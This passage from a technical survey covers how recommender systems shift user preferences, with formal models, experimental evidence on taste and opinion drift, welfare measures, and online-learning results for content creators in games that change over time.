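The dot product $p_t^\top q_t$ is her affinity for the item, and $\eta_t$ sets how easily her taste moves.

Take a user at (0.6, 0.8), who likes sports somewhat and travel more, and let $\eta=0.1$. The platform shows her a pure sports video, $q=(1,0)$:

1. Her affinity for it is 0.6.
2. The rule adds $0.1\times0.6=0.06$ to her sports coordinate, which gives (0.66, 0.80).
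3. This vector has length 1.037, and dividing by that gives (0.636, 0.771).

Her affinity for sports has risen from 0.60 to 0.64, and her affinity for travel has fallen from 0.80 to 0.77. After four sports videos she prefers sports, and after twenty her affinity for sports is 0.98. Had she started with a mild dislike of sports, at (−0.6, 0.8), the same videos would have made her dislike it ever more. In general, if the platform keeps showing the same item $q$,

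$$(p_t^\top q)^{-2}-1=(1+\eta)^{-2t}\,\big[(p_0^\top q)^{-2}-1\big]$$

(The paper's proposition leaves out the 2 in the exponent, but its proof includes it.) The right side shrinks to zero, so her affinity goes to 1 or −1, depending on its initial sign.

This makes the platform's job very easy. If regret is the gap between her affinity and a perfect 1, summed over all rounds, showing this user only sports leads to a total regret of about 3.2, however many rounds there are. Any item she likes even slightly is good enough in the long run. If the platform doesn't know which items those are, and ratings are noisy, it can test one of two suitably opposed items for a while and switch to the other if she dislikes it. Its regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

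In the earlier opinion models, everyone saw the same content and the population split into two opposite camps. Personalised feeds instead produce what Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. For example, if a thousand users start with different tastes and each sees only the closest of ten videos, they end up with only ten different tastes.

They therefore consider a different goal: leaving the user's taste where it was. Repeating the closest video fails unless it matches her taste exactly. Drawing videos at random can work, depending on which videos are drawn. Suppose she likes sports and travel equally. If the platform tosses a coin between pure sports and pure travel, the two pulls cancel on average wherever her taste is, so nothing brings her back after a run of sports videos. Suppose instead that it tosses a coin between a mostly-sports blend, (0.97, 0.26), and a mostly-travel blend,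 (0.26, 0.97). If her taste drifts towards sports, the mostly-travel blend pulls her back harder than the mostly-sports blend pulls her further towards sports.

The general condition is that her starting taste is the dominant eigenvector of $\sum_i\alpha_i q_iq_i^\top$, where $\alpha_i$ is the probability of recommending item $i$. This eigenvector is the direction in which the recommended items together pull most strongly. If she also becomes less impressionable over time, in the way the theorem requires, her taste converges to its starting point with high probability. If the chosen items are also similar enough in direction, her total departure from that starting point grows only logarithmically.

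The rule assumes that users watch whatever the platform shows them and never tire of anything they like. People do get bored, which would push their tastes the other way.

### A user with a memory

Agarwal and Brown allow many more kinds of change, including boredom. In Agarwal and Brown (2022), *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, the platform shows a menu of $k$ out of $n$ items and the user picks one. Her memory $v$ records what share of her past choices each item made up, and she picks item $i$ from menu $K$ with probability

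$$\frac{f_i(v)}{\sum_{j\in K}f_j(v)}$$

The platform doesn't know the functions $f_i$. A user forms habits if $f_i$ rises with item $i$'s share, and gets bored if $f_i$ falls as that share rises. The platform's reward for each item can change unpredictably from round to round.

It isn't obvious what benchmark to use for the platform's regret, because what the platform can achieve depends on the user's past choices. Suppose there are three topics, menus of two, and a user whose score for each topic is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of her past choices. She picks from each menu with probability proportional to the scores. If she has chosen all three topics equally often, the platform can get her to pick cooking half the time by always offering it. If she has split her choices equally between sports and travel and never picked cooking, the scores are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and she picks cooking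 about 15% of the time even if it's on every menu. A benchmark of 50% cooking would be reasonable after the first history but far out of reach after the second.

Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ against the best fixed way of choosing menus. Doing well late in the run may require an early commitment that the platform can't undo, and the platform can't know in time which commitment to make. Agarwal and Brown therefore compare the platform only with mixes of items that it could induce after any history, called the everywhere instantaneously realisable distributions (EIRD). Against this benchmark, they give an algorithm with regret of order $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm first steers the user through a small range of histories to learn how her memory affects her choices, and then uses what it learned to choose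 menus. It works only if her behaviour in that range is enough to predict her behaviour after any history.

If users are willing enough to pick any item on a menu, the EIRD set contains a close match for every sufficiently varied mix of items. A platform that keeps what its users consume varied therefore also has an easier problem, because it never leads them into habits that are hard to reverse.

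In a follow-up, Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, let old choices fade from memory and no longer need behaviour in a small range to predict everything else. It is enough that small changes in memory cause only small changes in the scores. If the user remembers roughly her last $T^c$ choices, the regret bound is of order

$$T^{\,1-c/4}$$

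Ignoring constants, average regret after a million rounds is 0.03 if the user remembers all her choices and 0.18 if she remembers about a thousand. Her tastes move faster when her memory is shorter, so the platform's estimates go out of date sooner. If she remembers only a fixed number of choices and her preferences can take any smooth form, every algorithm can have regret proportional to $T$ for an extremely long time.

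A platform can do much better when users like items more as they become familiar. Agarwal and Brown show that if each item's score stays roughly in proportion to its share of a user's memory, the platform can compete with nearly every mix of items, including one made up almost entirely of its most profitable item. It does so by moving her memory to whichever mix earns it the highest reward. Its regret is low because it has changed her habits to suit its own rewards, and the regret calculation doesn't include her view of the result.

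### Predicting a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a platform to predict how a new algorithm would change users before releasing it. The platform trains a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current tastes, an assumed formula for how tastes lead to choices turns that estimate into a prediction of her next click, and training improves the prediction. The platform can then simulate a user under the new algorithm, one click at a time.

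To decide which shifts are suspicious, they compare a user's simulated tastes with two baselines: her tastes at the start, and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed, which they call natural preference shifts. If she chooses item $x_t$, the platform's objective becomes

$$x_t^\top u_t+\nu_1\,x_t^\top u_0+\nu_2\,x_t^\top u_t^{\text{random}}$$

where $u_t$ is her taste now, $u_0$ her taste at the start and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ her taste under the random feed. The first term is ordinary engagement. The other two ask how much she would have valued the same item with her baseline tastes.

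Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, comparing algorithms that aim for the next click with algorithms that plan for long-run engagement. The table gives the total value of the chosen items by each standard:

| Algorithm | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next click, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
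| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users got nothing of value by their original standards. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, which is more than most advertising-funded platforms would willingly give up.

The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, by having users choose more predictably once they had acquired certain tastes. It shows what an algorithm can do when such an incentive exists, but doesn't measure how often one does. The learned model of users also overestimated how well the long-run algorithm would do when trained on that model without a penalty. It estimated a total of 7.17 across the three columns, when the true figure was 3.36, but still ranked the penalised version higher.

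### How far tastes move in experiments

Random assignment isolates endogenous drift because other influences on people's tastes affect both groups alike. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, had people read 50 comics from five series in under half an hour and rate each from 1 to 9. One group of 40 read the series in rotation, and the other 38 people read ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should have matched if tastes were fixed. Rotation raised the average rating by 0.57 points for a liberal political series and by 0.45 for a conservative one. There was no clear difference for two of the five series.

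People who read comics daily preferred long runs of one series to rotation by 0.4 to 0.7 points, while occasional readers preferred rotation by 0.6 to 1.5 points. So the same feed may strengthen one person's taste and bore another, which a single update rule for all users would not capture. However, the subgroups had only about 20 people each, and boredom that sets in within half an hour may be gone by the next day.

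Political opinions seem to move less in that time. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube. In the first three, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average. After each video, they chose the next from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, and for others two did.

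The slanted suggestions led liberals to choose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives 12 points fewer. But opinions hardly moved. Most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, in studies large enough to detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, in one study. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues chose the videos themselves and made them steadily more extreme for some people, again without a substantial effect on opinions. They don't rule out effects over months or on a small, vulnerable group.

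A longer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release on the study. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that the move raised the share of people who prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation and immigration, by 4.7 percentage points, and the share who thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

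Switching in the other direction, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, didn't reverse the shift. Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require a lasting change in people's views. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so it still influenced what appeared in their chronological feeds. A model in which recommendations have lasting effects only through a user's preferences would miss this effect, which persists through the accounts a user follows.

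The experiments on YouTube-style videos and X differ in platform, topic, measure and length, so the extra weeks may not explain the different results. Both also measured opinions, whereas the models describe tastes for content. The comics experiment is the closest test of those tastes, and it lasted half an hour. None of these studies gives a figure that could replace the $\eta=0.1$ in the worked example. At that value, four videos changed someone's favourite topic, which is probably much too fast for most people.

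### Judging welfare when tastes change

Return to the user who starts at (0.6, 0.8), and compare twenty sports videos with twenty travel videos under Dean and Morgenstern's rule. Her average affinity for what she watches depends on which of her tastes does the judging:

| Feed | Tastes at the start | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Travel | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

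The travel feed is a third better when judged by her starting tastes, but the two feeds are almost equally good when judged by her final tastes, because each feed has led her to like what it shows.

Most recommender systems in effect judge recommendations by users' tastes at the time, since they count engagement as it happens. This respects what people want now, but it also gives a top score to a platform that changes its users' tastes to match its content, as the long-run algorithm in Carroll and colleagues' simulation did.

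Judging by starting tastes removes that reward, but it also counts against every change for the better, such as learning to enjoy jazz. Carroll and colleagues themselves call this standard very crude. Dean and Morgenstern's goal of keeping tastes unchanged has a further problem. In their model, an item with zero affinity doesn't change the user's tastes, so a feed of videos that leave her indifferent would achieve the goal perfectly.

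The random-feed baseline is meant to allow for natural change. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the tastes a person would develop if she could survey all content and choose freely, and a random feed is their practical substitute. But a random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects the mix of content available. If 90% of that content is sports, so is 90% of the feed, and becoming a sports fan counts as natural change. The baseline therefore depends on what creators have made, which in turn depends on the platform. Adding the three standards together, as their penalised objective does, hedges against the faults of each one. They weighted the three equally in their experiments, and their method gives no basis for choosing the weights.

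One could also ask people afterwards how well the recommendations suited them. In the comics experiment, those who chose their own comics were the most likely to say that the selection had captured their preferences well, although their ratings along the way weren't the highest. Answers given afterwards can therefore reflect something that ratings miss, perhaps the value of having chosen. But people give these answers after the feed has shaped their preferences, so the user in the example would report after twenty sports videos that sports suits her very well.

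The price of anarchy also depends on whether outcomes are judged by users' starting or final tastes. When 70% of users want sports, both creators make sports videos, and with fixed tastes the price of anarchy is 1.43. If travel fans instead start with a slight interest in sports, an affinity of 0.1, and keep watching the sports videos, then under the same rule with $\eta=0.1$ they prefer sports after 25 videos and eventually like little else. The price of anarchy is still about 1.4 by their starting tastes, but it is close to 1 by their final tastes, meaning that users lose almost nothing from competition between the creators.

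## Learning while preferences drift on their own

When users' tastes drift exogenously, the game changes while creators are still learning to play it. Creator $i$ now earns $u_{i,t}(s)$ in round $t$ if the creators post $s$, and each round has its own equilibria and best possible welfare.

### A creator who switches too late

In the sports and travel game, suppose the share of sports fans falls evenly from 0.70 to 0.60 over $T$ rounds, while the rival posts sports throughout. In round $t$ the share is $x_t=0.70-0.10\,t/T$. The other creator earns $x_t/2$ from sports and $1-x_t$ from travel, so the advantage of travel is

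$$(1-x_t)-\frac{x_t}{2}=-0.05+0.15\,\frac tT$$

Travel becomes the better choice at $T/3$, when $x_t=2/3$. But a creator who always picks the topic with the higher total payoff so far switches only at $2T/3$, because travel takes until then to make up its deficit from the first third. Over a long run, Hedge behaves similarly, since its weights depend only on total payoffs.

With 1,200 rounds, the creator's options compare as follows:

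| Creator's plan | Total earnings | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always sports | 390 | 0.65 |
| Always travel | 420 | 1.00 |
| Follow total payoffs (switch at round 800) | 420 | 0.78 |
| Switch when travel becomes better (round 400) | 430 | 0.89 |

The creator who follows total payoffs earns exactly as much as the best fixed action, so external regret is zero. Dynamic regret picks up the late switch, because it compares each round with the best action for that round:

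$$\text{DynReg}_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{s_i'}u_{i,t}(s_i',s_{-i}^t)-u_{i,t}(s^t)\Big]$$

The only change from external regret is that the maximum is inside the sum. The creator's dynamic regret is 10, while travel fans lose about 140 on the same scale from the delay because they get nothing for another 400 rounds. The creator has little reason to hurry, since moving to travel means giving up half of the sports audience to the rival.

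No method keeps dynamic regret low under every kind of change. If a fair coin decides in each round which topic the whole audience wants, any creator guesses wrong half the time on average, while the benchmark uses the right topic every round. Useful guarantees therefore have to assume some limit on how much the game changes.

### Forgetting old evidence

One remedy is to give old rounds less weight. If the creator multiplies the weight of all past payoffs by 0.98 after every round, the effective memory is about 50 rounds. The creator then switches about 50 rounds late instead of 400, and dynamic regret falls from 10 to about 0.16.

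This assumes that the creator can see what travel would have earned. A creator who sees only their own earnings has to keep posting occasional travel videos to find out, and random variation in views obscures the difference between topics. A hundred rounds after the turning point, travel still earns only 0.0125 more than sports. A creator with a short memory adapts quickly but has few observations for detecting such a small difference.

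Restarting has a similar effect. The creator runs an ordinary no-regret method for a while, discards everything it has learned and starts again. Crippa, Gur and Light (2025), in *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems*, study what happens when all the players use methods like this. Their main example has two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. Customers become much more sensitive to price halfway through the season, so the higher price is always better in the first half and the lower one in the second. In simulations, the sellers settled on the better price only in the first half when both used Exp3, but found it in both halves when they used Exp3S, which gives every action a small share of the total weight in each round.

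Crippa and colleagues proved that players can on average track the changing set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) if the number of changes in the game grows more slowly than $T$. Players can do this with suitably tuned Exp3S, or by restarting any no-regret method at intervals that grow with $T$ but stay much shorter than the average time between changes.

The guarantee in their theorem depends on how many times the game changes, regardless of how small each change is. It suits a market that stays the same for long stretches and then shifts abruptly. In the sports and travel example, the game changes slightly in every round, so the theorem gives no guarantee, even though tastes move by only 0.10 in total. Crippa and colleagues say it is less clear how to define tracking error when a game changes smoothly.

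Adapting to change doesn't guarantee creators better equilibria when tastes don't change. Crippa and colleagues proved that in a fixed game, players who meet these stricter standards can still end up at any coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In the proof, players follow an agreed schedule and switch to a standard learning method if anyone deviates.

### Welfare when the creators themselves change

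*Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies how well a changing group of learners can do together. After every round, each player has a small probability $p$ of being replaced by a new one. An adversary may choose the newcomers' characteristics, and nobody announces the replacements. Players have $1/p$ rounds to learn on average, or 100 rounds at $p=0.01$.

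The players are assumed to have low adaptive regret. This means that over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, they have low external regret compared with the best fixed action for that stretch. Such a player can't stick for long with an action that used to be good but no longer is.

The usual welfare proof compares each player's earnings with what their part of the best outcome would have paid. With a changing population, one replacement can alter everybody's part. Suppose four creators cover four topics:

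| Creator | Can make | Best plan before | Best plan after D is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sports or travel | sports | travel |
| B | travel or cooking | travel | cooking |
| C | cooking or gardening | cooking | gardening |
| D | gardening only, then sports only | gardening | sports |

Only D has changed, but the best plan now requires every creator to make something new. If such changes are frequent, creators don't have time to learn their parts. A less ambitious plan would keep A, B and C on their current topics and leave out gardening. It covers three topics instead of four, but it is stable enough to serve as a benchmark.

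Lykouris and colleagues therefore look for plans that are close to optimal and change rarely. For an auction in which each buyer wants one item, they round buyers' values down to a limited number of levels and give items to the highest bidders in order. An item then changes hands only if its owner leaves or somebody values it at a higher level. This plan achieves about half the best possible welfare, and competition between the buyers reduces welfare by at most another factor of about two, so learners get at least about a quarter of the optimum. The result allows a turnover rate $p$ that doesn't shrink as the number of buyers grows, so many buyers can change in every round.

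For some large markets, stable plans can come from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing results that barely depend on any one person's data. Such a plan also barely changes when one player leaves. The guarantee improves to about half the optimum, even when nearly a constant fraction of the players can change every round.

This model fits creators who join and leave a platform better than it fits drifting audiences. In principle, one could describe a change in the audience as a change in every creator's characteristics. But steady drift would then change all of them in every round, making the theorem's error term too large for the result to be informative.

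### A welfare bound for drifting tastes

The same kind of argument can handle drifting tastes if the game is smooth in each round. The bound below is a direct application of smoothness, derived here for engagement pay and top-K recommendation. Yao and colleagues' proof for fixed tastes uses an inequality whose constant $c$ depends only on the length of the list and the randomness of users' choices. If those stay the same, so does $c$, however tastes move. Let $W_t$ be welfare in round $t$ and $s^{*t}$ the best set of choices for that round. Then

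$$\sum_i u_{i,t}(s_i^{*t},s_{-i}^t)\ \ge\ c\,\big[W_t(s^{*t})-W_t(s^t)\big]$$

The left side is what the creators would have earned if each had separately tried their part of the best outcome. That can't exceed their actual earnings plus their dynamic regret for the round. Under engagement pay, their actual earnings add up to $W_t(s^t)$. Summing over all rounds, with $D$ for the total dynamic regret of all creators, gives

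$$\sum_t W_t(s^t)+D\ \ge\ c\sum_t W_t(s^{*t})-c\sum_t W_t(s^t)$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t W_t(s^t)\ \ge\ \frac{c}{1+c}\cdot\frac1T\sum_t W_t(s^{*t})-\frac{D}{(1+c)\,T}$$

If creators randomise, the same bound holds for expected values. With five-item lists and $\beta=0.1$, $c$ is about 1.19, so users get at least 54% of the average optimum, minus the last term. If ten creators each have an average dynamic regret of 0.01 per round, with pay and welfare counted per user, that term is about 0.05.

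Crippa and colleagues also give welfare bounds for smooth games that change over time. The share of optimal welfare these bounds guarantee can rise when players compete with benchmarks that allow more changes of action.

### Can creators keep dynamic regret low?

Even if tastes drift slowly, a creator's best choice can change quickly because rivals keep changing what they post. Suppose $x$ stays at 0.65 and each creator responds to what the other posted in the previous round. If both start with sports, each earns 0.325 but would have earned 0.35 from travel, so both switch. Each then earns 0.175 from travel but would have earned 0.65 from sports, so both switch back. Their dynamic regret averages 0.25 each per round although tastes haven't changed, and a shorter memory would not help because they already respond only to the previous round.

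In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) point out a more basic obstacle. If every player's dynamic regret grew more slowly than $T$, then in most rounds the players would be at an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain much by changing only their own strategy. Under a standard conjecture about how hard such equilibria are to find, any efficient method leaves the players' total dynamic regret proportional to $T$ in some games, even with two players and fixed payoffs. Many particular games are much easier than this worst case.

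The welfare proof requires less than low dynamic regret because it compares each creator only with their part in the best outcome, which may rarely change. In the sports and travel game, it is best throughout for one creator to cover sports and the other travel. Since these parts never change, low external regret is enough for the bound. With $c=1$, which suits this simplified game, users get at least about half of the optimum even if the creators react late to the drift.

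Low external regret does not guarantee that users are served well when the best outcome changes over time. Suppose there are ten topics and two creators, and every $T/10$ rounds the whole audience moves on to the next topic. One creator always posts on the first topic and the other always on the second. Each serves the whole audience for a tenth of the rounds and could not have done better with any other fixed topic, so neither has any external regret. But users get something they like in only a fifth of the rounds, while a creator who followed the audience could have served them in every round.

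Between these extremes, creators need low regret against plans with a limited number of changes. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this is achievable even in general games. In a fixed game with full feedback, a suitable method has regret of order $K^{3/4}T^{1/4}$ against the best plan that divides time into $K$ stretches and plays one action in each. When the exact optimum changes too often, the approach of Lykouris and colleagues suggests comparing creators with a steadier plan. If that plan achieves 90% of the optimum, the guaranteed share falls from 54% to about 49%, but creators have far fewer changes to follow.

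### Tracking a moving equilibrium

The welfare bound doesn't say what creators will post. Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Time-Varying Games*, give conditions under which players stay close to the current Nash equilibrium. Players choose from a continuous range of actions, and each player's payoff is concave in their own action. The direction in which player $i$'s payoff rises fastest is $v_i(s)$, and $v(s)$ collects these directions for all players. The game must be strongly monotone, meaning that for some $\alpha>0$ and any two sets of choices $s$ and $s'$,

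$$\langle v(s')-v(s),\,s'-s\rangle\le-\alpha\|s'-s\|^2$$

Such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and the players' incentives together pull them towards it. Players use mirror descent, a family of methods that includes Hedge. In its simplest form, each player takes a small step in the direction that seems to raise their payoff. If the step leads outside the allowed actions, the player moves to the nearest allowed one.

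Let $s_t^*$ be the equilibrium in round $t$. The equilibrium variation and the tracking error are

$$V(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|s_{t+1}^*-s_t^*\|,\qquad \text{err}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|s_t-s_t^*\|^2$$

If $V(T)$ grows no faster than $T^r$, and players get noisy but unbiased information about which way to move, step sizes that shrink like $t^{-(1-r)/3}$ keep the expected error at order

$$T^{(2+r)/3}$$

The theorem also assumes that incentives are bounded and change smoothly with players' actions. The proof divides the run into blocks of $\Delta$ rounds:

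1. By strong monotonicity, the squared distance from equilibrium in each round is at most $\frac1\alpha\langle v_t(s_t),\,s_t^*-s_t\rangle$.
2. Within a block, replace the moving equilibrium $s_t^*$ with the equilibrium at the start of the block. The players are then up against a fixed target, and the usual proof of low external regret limits the error. With well-chosen steps this part is of order $\sqrt\Delta$ per block, or $T/\sqrt\Delta$ over all $T/\Delta$ blocks.
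3. The replacement adds an error in each round of at most a constant times the distance the equilibrium has moved since the block began. Over the whole run, this comes to at most order $\Delta\,V(T)$.
4. Longer blocks reduce the error in step 2 and increase the one in step 3. The two balance at $\Delta=(T/V(T))^{2/3}$, which gives a total of $T^{2/3}V(T)^{1/3}$, or $T^{(2+r)/3}$.

The blocks exist only in the proof, so players don't need to restart, but they need a rough estimate of $r$ to choose the best step sizes.

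For $r=0.5$ the total error is of order $T^{5/6}$. The table ignores constants:

| Growth of $V(T)$ | Total squared error | Average after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded ($r=0$) | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |
| $T^{1/2}$ ($r=0.5$) | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.10 |
| $T$ ($r=1$) | $T$ | 1 |

An average squared error of 0.10 means a typical distance of about 0.3, which is large in an embedding space where all vectors have length 1. A creator who posts once a day would take more than 2,700 years to reach a million rounds.

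Creators who see only their own earnings do worse. In Duvocelle and colleagues' version for this case, each player makes a small random change to their current action and uses the payoff to estimate which way to move. Smaller changes make the estimate less biased but noisier. Balancing bias and noise in the paper's general bound gives a total error of order $T^{(4+r)/5}$. At $r=0.5$, the average error after a million rounds is then about 0.25 instead of 0.10.

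### Drift at a constant speed

In the sports and travel example, tastes move by 0.10 in total, however large $T$ is, so they drift more slowly in a longer run. If tastes instead keep moving at the same speed, the equilibrium may keep moving too. An equilibrium that moves by $v$ in every round has $V(T)=vT$, so $r=1$ and the theorem no longer shows that average error goes to zero.

A single creator is enough to see why some error remains. Suppose the ideal content is a point that moves by 0.001 per round. In each round the creator gets an estimate of how far away it is, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and moves by a fraction $\gamma$ of the estimated distance. In the long run,

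| Step size $\gamma$ | Lag behind the ideal | Spread due to noise | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Creators who adjust in small steps fall behind as preferences drift, but larger steps make them overreact to chance variation in feedback. More rounds don't help, because old feedback reflects preferences that have since changed. If the drift is slow, the error stays modest, so creators can still roughly track their audience even without a theorem that guarantees zero error.

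Creators who expect tastes to settle should take smaller steps over time. Duvocelle and colleagues proved that if the game converges to a strictly monotone one (a slightly weaker condition than strong monotonicity), players converge to its equilibrium with probability 1. This requires shrinking steps, and $1/t$ works if the game settles fast enough. In the single-creator example, a creator using steps of $1/t$ averages all past evidence. After 1,000 rounds of constant drift, the ideal has moved by 1, and the creator is about 0.5 behind and falling further back. Experienced creators who have stopped reacting to feedback may therefore do well with a stable audience but fall behind a changing one.

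### When equilibria jump

$V(T)$ measures how far the equilibrium moves, which can be a poor measure of how much the game has changed. When the rival is on sports, the other creator's best choice switches from sports to travel as $x$ falls below 2/3. If $x$ alternates between 0.668 and 0.666, the best choice changes every round, so $V(T)$ grows in proportion to $T$. Yet a creator who always stays on sports loses at most 0.001 per round.

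Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which the game has only one equilibrium at a time. Two players each choose between two actions, and the payoffs are $\delta$, $2\delta$ or zero. Swapping $\delta$ and $2\delta$ changes the equilibrium probability of the first action from 1/3 to 2/3, no matter how small $\delta$ is. They therefore define a new measure that replaces the exact equilibria with any sequence of approximate ones and adds a term for how far each is from exact. Here, players who always choose at random stay close to equilibrium, so the new measure can be tiny while $V(T)$ exceeds $T/2$.

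With this measure, they prove a tracking result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players use optimistic gradient descent, which uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next round's. Their average gain from switching goes to zero if the measure and the sum of squared payoff changes both grow more slowly than $T$. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a form of regret that gives older rounds exponentially less weight. It gives conditions under which this regret goes to zero, which ensures that players track the current equilibrium.

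Potential games avoid the problem of jumps in another way. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that if players adjust their probabilities by gradient descent with small enough steps, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\text{gap}_t)^2=O\big(\Phi_{\max}+V_\Phi\big)$$

Here $\text{gap}_t$ is the most any player could gain by switching in round $t$, $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the size of the potential, and $V_\Phi$ is the sum of the largest falls in the potential, over all combinations of choices, from each round to the next. As sports fans decline from 70% to 60%, the potential with both creators on sports falls from 1.05 to 0.90, and it falls by no more for any other combination. $V_\Phi$ is therefore 0.15, whatever the number of rounds, and the average gap goes to zero despite the jump at 2/3. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) extends this approach to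 players with a common interest who choose from a continuous range of actions.

Users can be poorly served even when the gap is small. At $x=0.60$, the sports and travel game has an equilibrium in which each creator independently posts sports 80% of the time. Neither could gain by switching, but average welfare is only 0.72. Two creators who start out alike and adjust in the same way would follow this equilibrium as tastes drift, but any small difference between them would tend to grow until one specialised in travel.

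### Which recommender games meet the conditions

When content can vary continuously, top-K recommendation generally fails Duvocelle and colleagues' conditions for tracking a drifting equilibrium, because they require smooth incentives and its payoffs jump. Softmax exposure games have smooth payoffs, but these aren't generally concave, and there may be no pure equilibrium to track. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of genre and quality has no pure equilibrium.

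Some of Madmon and colleagues' ranking games are strongly monotone. In these games, creators share exposure according to a concave score and are penalized for straying from their original documents. Suppose distance is squared Euclidean distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is $g(t)=2-t$, and every creator has a positive penalty weight $\lambda_i$. The game is then socially concave, and the penalties make the sum of payoffs strongly concave. Together, these two properties imply strong monotonicity.

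In such a game, a shift in tastes moves the equilibrium by at most the size of the total change in creators' incentives divided by $\alpha$, so a small shift can't make it jump. The result also covers what creators actually post, while Madmon and colleagues' theorem covers only their average content. When tastes are fixed, the result guarantees that creators using mirror descent with suitable step sizes converge, as the simulated creators did. The guarantee weakens when creators care little about their original documents, because $\alpha$ then shrinks towards zero.

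The results for potential games apply when creators choose from a finite list of topics or items and know what each would have earned. They cover the sports and travel game, games under the Shapley mediator, and Yao and colleagues' rule that makes welfare the potential. The zero-sum results apply to two creators who compete for a fixed amount of exposure, because one creator gains a user only when the other loses one. They don't extend to three or more creators in general.

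The welfare bound is the guarantee that carries over to top-K platforms, because it requires neither continuity nor a unique equilibrium. It does require the platform to rank items by users' current tastes. If the platform still sends travel videos to people who have moved on to cooking, creators learn to serve tastes that users no longer have. This mismatch won't show up in the creators' regret as long as the platform keeps rewarding them for the old tastes.

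## From 2024: users and creators changing each other

When creators follow their audience, their new content may also change what that audience likes. In the models so far, either recommendations change users' tastes while the content stays fixed, or creators respond to users whose tastes they can't affect. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) let both tastes and content change in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. They proved that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, tastes and content end up in one camp or in two opposite ones. This casts doubt on adding variety, a common remedy for narrow feeds. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) still cites their work as the model of how users and creators evolve together.

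### One round of the model

User $j$ has a taste $u_j$ and creator $i$ has a style $v_i$. Both are vectors of length 1, or points on a sphere, so the dot product runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). Each round has three steps:

1. The platform shows each user one creator. In the standard case, it uses the softmax rule from exposure games: the probability $p_{ij}$ that user $j$ sees creator $i$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\langle u_j,v_i\rangle}$.
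2. The user's taste changes to
$$\mathcal P\big(u_j+\eta_u\,f(v_i,u_j)\,v_i\big)$$
3. The creator's style changes to
$$\mathcal P\Big(v_i+\frac{\eta_c}{|J_i|}\sum_{j\in J_i}\operatorname{sign}(\langle u_j,v_i\rangle)\,u_j\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal P$ rescales a vector to length 1, $J_i$ is the set of users who saw creator $i$, and $\eta_u$ and $\eta_c$ set how fast users and creators move. The function $f$ is positive if the user likes the content and negative if she dislikes it. If $f$ is the dot product, step 2 is Dean and Morgenstern's rule. Step 3 moves creators towards the tastes of users who liked their work and away from the tastes of users who disliked it.

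The sensitivity $\kappa$ sets how strongly the platform favours close matches, and at $\kappa=0$ the platform picks at random. Lin and colleagues call this sensitivity $\beta$. In the top-K welfare bound, however, $\beta$ is the noise size, which equals $1/\kappa$, so $\beta=0.1$ in the examples for that bound corresponds to $\kappa=10$ here.

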